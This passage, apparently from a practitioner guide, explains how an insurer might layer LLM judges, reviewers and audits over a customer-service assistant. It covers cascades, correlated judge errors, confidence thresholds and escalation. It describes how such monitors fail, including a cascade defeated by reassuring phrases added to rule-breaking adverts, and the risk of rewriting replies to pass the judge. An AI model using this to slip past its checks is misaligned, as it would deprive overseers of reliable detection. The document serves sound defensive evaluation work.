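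| Stronger judge | Also the full policy and the claims record | $0.05 per reply | Failures it confirms or can't settle, with quotations |
| Specialist reviewer | The same material, but no verdicts until the reviewer has recorded one | Five minutes per reply | Confirmed failures and disputes about policy |
| Owner | Confirmed failures and how often they occur | Hours per decision | Changes to the assistant or its checks |

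A simple first check should be able to flag a reply, but it shouldn't be able to clear a reply of faults it can't detect. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, built a cascade to check invented advertisements for crypto assets against the UK rule that promotions must be fair, clear and not misleading. A keyword counter scored each advertisement, and only those with scores close to the middle went to an LLM judge. Sarkar then added reassuring phrases to advertisements that broke the rule. The judge alone was still right about 92% of them, but the cascade got every one wrong because their keyword scores were too far from the middle for them to reach the judge. The test used only 28 altered advertisements across two rules, but any cascade with a weak first layer has this problem. This one also saved little computation, since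 it normally sent 89% of inputs to the judge.

### One day of traffic

Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies a day and 1% of them fail. As an illustration, the table applies two operating points from the clinical-note checks for missing facts, though an insurer's rates would differ. The 1% is also an assumption. In a related audit, Fox and colleagues report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes from three commercial scribes.

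| | Single prompt with reasoning | Four-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate / false-alarm rate | 36.9% / 6.2% | 24.6% / 2.7% |
| Replies flagged | 6,507 | 2,919 |
| Flags that are right | 369 (5.7%) | 246 (8.4%) |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | 542 hours | 243 hours |
| Failures that pass | 631 | 754 |

The reviewers are by far the largest cost. If each reads for seven hours a day, the single prompt needs 77 reviewers and the four-step check needs 35. Choosing cheaper models at the expense of accuracy would therefore cost more overall. Halving the single prompt's false alarms would save about 256 hours of review a day, or roughly $10,000 at $40 an hour, so the insurer could spend up to ten cents more per reply on a check that did so.

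The insurer could also have a stronger judge re-examine the 6,507 flags. Suppose this judge keeps 80% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones. The reviewers' work drops to about 127 hours, but they find only 295 failures. Because the second judge sees only flagged replies, it can't recover any of the 631 failures that were never flagged, and it will wrongly clear some that the earlier check caught.

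To catch more failures, the additional check has to read replies that have passed. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a cascade that does this for a competition in extracting skills from text. A judge from another model family re-examined 31,557 items that had passed the earlier tests and lowered the grades of 6,449. This added only about 1% to the number of calls, because few items had passed those tests. Most of the insurer's replies pass, so doing the same there would mean rereading more than 90,000 replies.

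Some failures will get past every check however the insurer arranges them, and it needs its audit of unflagged replies to estimate how many. With the single prompt, 93,493 replies go unflagged and 631 of them fail, or about 0.67%. A daily audit of 300 would contain about two failures. Scaling up from two failures gives an estimate of about 620 missed per day, but the 95% range is about 75 to 2,200, and on roughly one day in eight the sample would contain no failures. Pooling a week's audits gives about 14 failures in 2,100 replies and narrows the daily range to about 340–1,050, assuming that the reviewers overlook none.

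The audit takes 25 hours a day. If an insurer spent that time reviewing only flagged replies, where failures are more common, it would see 369 confirmed failures and have no evidence of the other 631. If an update then made the judge worse at detecting failures, the number of flags would fall and the assistant would seem to have improved. Complaints wouldn't correct that impression, because users objected to few of the failures that Potts and Sudhof counted.

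### When layers share a blind spot

Combining checks adds little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, 8 of 1,000 failures get past all three. If they all miss the same failures, 200 get through, as many as with one check.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous enough to divide people too, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of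 the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

The results for cascades are similar. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the errors about which Jev was most confident, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The figures for the Decider were 86.5% and 47.9%. Each vendor's more expensive model also repeated most of these errors. Human raters had split on many of the items involved, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. The researchers also replayed cascades that sent Jev's or the Decider's uncertain verdicts to an inexpensive LLM judge. These cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge,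 but on most benchmarks a cascade could match the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. An insurer can therefore save money by using a cascade of judges, but is unlikely to catch many more failures.

Layers complement each other better when they draw on different information. For example, a search for counsel's sentence doesn't depend on a model's knowledge, and a claims handler may remember an exception that isn't in any prompt.

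### Letting a judge abstain

Escalation works better if the judge's confidence indicates when its verdict is likely to be wrong. In selective evaluation, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and other cases go to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a statistical guarantee for judges that choose the better of two answers.

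The researchers first needed a usable measure of confidence, because both the probability a model assigned to its verdict and its stated confidence were too high. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chats, both measures were off by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers instead had the model judge each pair five times, each time with five example verdicts chosen to imitate a different human annotator. They used the average probability of the winning answer as the confidence, which fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. This reduced the average error to about 10 points.

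They then set the threshold using about 500 pairs with human labels. Suppose the goal is at most 10% disagreement with people. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the number of labelled pairs above the threshold. For example, 12 disagreements in 200 pairs is 6%, and the 90% upper bound is just under 9%, so the threshold can be relaxed further. At the next step, 20 disagreements in 250 pairs is 8%, but the upper bound is nearly 11%, so the procedure goes back to the previous threshold.

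The guarantee can be written as:

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the highest disagreement rate the team will accept. The inequality holds only with a chosen probability, 90% in the experiments, because an unlucky set of labelled pairs can produce a bad threshold.

In tests on real chats, the method met its goal of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 trials. It gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and left the rest undecided. When GPT-4 judged every pair, its verdicts matched people's only about 78% of the time. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound, met the goal in only 54% of trials. The full method tried two cheaper models first and used GPT-4 for 17.5% of its verdicts. But because it simulated five annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With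 one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than using GPT-4 alone.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic the judge will later grade, and that the human labels are the right standard. The guarantee still held when the researchers tested it on answers from models that had supplied none of the labelled pairs. That is a fairly mild change, and a new insurance product or a revised policy could alter the judge's errors much more.

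For soft failures, the larger problem is that the guarantee measures raw agreement. When only 1% of replies fail, a judge that confidently passes everything would satisfy a 95% guarantee. Simulating annotators doesn't help if the prompt lacks the bereavement exception, because all five simulated annotators will miss it, and their agreement will raise the judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues found that their judges tended to abstain on pairs where people also disagreed. Abstaining helps with disputes over *du* and *Sie*, but people who know about the exception would agree on whether to mention it. The insurer therefore also needs a minimum detection rate, measured on replies known to fail.

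Later methods improve parts of this procedure. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, so that position bias is less likely to be mistaken for confidence. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the measured rate was 9.7–9.9%, although the method guarantees the limit only on average over possible sets of labelled pairs. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two answers. It produces a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then either certifies a single choice or escalates.

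Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) is closer to what the insurer needs, because it gives the judge new evidence. When the judge is uncertain whether a factual answer is correct, the system searches the web and asks again. If the judge is still uncertain, the system marks the case for human review, a step the researchers did not implement. In one test, the judge settled about 45% of cases without searching. But the system would not search if the judge were confident that the 14-day rule answers the daughter's question. The insurer should therefore retrieve the bereavement clause whenever a customer mentions a death, however confident the judge is.

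### Before or after the reply is sent

A check can hold a reply until the reply passes, or it can run after the customer has received the reply. Blocking suits failures that do serious harm, are hard to undo and can be detected quickly with few false alarms, such as an unauthorised promise or a missing legal sentence. It also suits the use of informal *du* in a message to a bereaved customer, because an apology can't fully make up for it. Later checks suit faults that take several readers to judge or show up only across many replies, such as an assistant expressing sympathy to every customer.

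Missing information can belong in either group, depending on the base rate. If the single prompt blocked replies across all traffic, it would hold 6,138 sound replies a day to stop 369 failing ones. Replacing each held reply with a refusal would leave thousands of customers without an answer. If the insurer instead checked only replies to messages about a death, and 50 of 500 such replies a day omitted the exception, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean holding about 46 replies, of which 18 fail. Claims handlers could deal with all the held replies in under four hours. The insurer could also have the assistant rewrite a held reply and then run the check again, but only once, to avoid optimising replies against the judge.

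The other objection to blocking is that it adds delay. In 2024 the developers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, decided to check its answers after testers provoked problems that better prompts seemed unlikely to fix. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), they considered a separate model call for each check, which would be more transparent and flexible than one combined call but slower and more expensive. By 2026 an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, mainly because the developers preferred accurate models to fast ones. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users found this acceptable but were more satisfied with simulated faster answers. Showing each answer as the model writes it also tested well, but it would require redesigning some safety checks, presumably because a check can't block words that the user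 has already read. The insurer can limit delay by running its blocking checks in parallel and leaving the other checks until later.

Checks made after an answer is sent need people assigned to them. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* describes a manual review of more than 1,000 questions and answers as part of the pilots. But the government's published record of the tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, lists only the user under human review. Users can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them. This is a sensible extra safeguard, but the daughter has no reason to look for an exception she hasn't heard of.

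Some messages should go to a person before the assistant answers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that questions customers and decides where to send them. In its developers' tests, more than 90% of its handovers to people were right, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. Automated and human ratings of qualities such as empathy agreed only about 60% of the time, so these qualities seem harder to judge than whether a customer needs a person.

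### Who responds, and how quickly

The route for a failure should depend on how serious the failure is and whether the insurer can still undo the harm. The times below are suggestions.

| Failure | Before sending | After sending |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and hard to undo, such as a missing deadline | Hold it; a specialist replies within 15 minutes | Tell the owner within an hour and contact the customer the same day |
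| Critical but still correctable, such as a promise nobody has relied on | Rewrite once and recheck | Send a correction within one working day |
| Major, such as a cheerful greeting after a death | Rewrite once and recheck | A specialist reviews it within two working days |
| Minor | Send it and record the fault | Review such faults together each week |

The response has to arrive before the customer is likely to act. The daughter has about three weeks to claim, but she could give up within minutes of reading the reply. If no specialist is free, the customer should hear that a person will answer and by when.

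Promises and missing policy information go to a claims handler, licensing questions to a lawyer, and forms of address to native readers. When two checks disagree about a critical criterion, the reply goes to a person. The owner should decide in advance what to drop when the queue is too long. Minor flags can wait, but the audit should continue, because the checks may miss the most in a busy week.

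The owner needs a rule for when to step in. For example, if reviewers confirm three critical failures of the same kind in a week, all messages on that subject go to people until a fix has passed its tests.

### From a confirmed failure to a new test

Once a failure reaches the owner, the team can make it easier to catch next time:

1. **Confirm it.** A person checks the judge's verdict before anyone changes the assistant.
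2. **Look for others.** The team searches past replies for the same fault and contacts the customers affected.
3. **Find the cause.** The policy clause may be missing from the assistant's documents, from the search results or from the judge's prompt.
4. **Add a criterion and tests.** An expert writes the criterion, then varies the customer's message to produce several test cases.
5. **Rerun the whole suite.** The new criterion should catch the failure without rejecting replies that experts have approved.

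*RAGAL* (2026), an account of a technical support assistant at a government agency, shows why a person should confirm a failure. The assistant could only suggest solutions, but its judge compared its answers with what human operators had done and penalised it for not carrying out the solutions itself. This produced a false hallucination rate of 60%, which people discovered by checking 20 verdicts. After the developers corrected the rubric, people checked another 21 verdicts and found about 76% of them sound. The agency now bases decisions on totals for each application, and edits its documents in response to a single verdict only if a person confirms it.

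The last step protects against side effects. Anthropic warns that teams without evals notice problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. New criteria also add false alarms, so the team should merge duplicate criteria and remove those that no longer catch anything important.

The criterion should be as specific as the failure. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria that the developers based on findings from early pilots, including groundedness, which requires answers to follow the retrieved government pages. The insurer's 14-day answer could pass that criterion but would fail a test that checks for the 30-day deadline.

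### The refund reply, layer by layer

The original refund reply has so many faults that almost any layer would flag it:

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A search finds *du* |
| Narrow classifiers | The label "reports a death" selects the bereavement rubric and triggers a search for counsel's sentence about the deadline, which is missing |
| Structured judge | The reply fails the criteria for the right to claim and the deadline, so the system holds it; without the claims record, the verdict on the promise is uncertain |
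| Stronger judge | The claims record shows that nobody has approved a payment, so the promise fails too |
| Specialist reviewer | A claims handler sends the 39-word reply with counsel's sentence added |
| Owner | The owner learns that about 50 replies a day omit the exception and sends all messages about a death to claims handlers until a fix passes its tests |

All the checks should run, even after one finds a fault. If the system stopped after flagging *du* and asked only for the formal pronoun, the corrected reply would still omit the exception.

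Now suppose that nobody has put the bereavement exception into any rule, rubric or prompt, and that the assistant writes a better-mannered reply in formal German:

> I am sorry that your father has died. You can cancel a travel policy for a full refund within 14 days of purchase. Please send us the policy number and a colleague will check.

The rules find no *du*, and the judges find a suitable tone, no promise and a correct statement of the 14-day rule. The stronger judge could have found the exception in the full policy, but the structured judge reports high confidence, so the reply isn't escalated. The reply goes out, and the insurer's records show that it passed every automated check. The most serious objection to a layered system is that a long record of passes looks reassuring even when every check had the same gap.

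A purely random audit can still find the omission, but it may take a while. If 50 such replies go out each day, a random audit of 300 has about a 15% chance of including one, rising to about two thirds over a week. The insurer can improve its chances by reserving 50 of the 300 audits for the 500 replies to messages that mention a death, and weighting the results when it estimates the overall failure rate. The reserved audits will almost certainly include at least one faulty reply each day, and a claims handler who knows the policy should do them.
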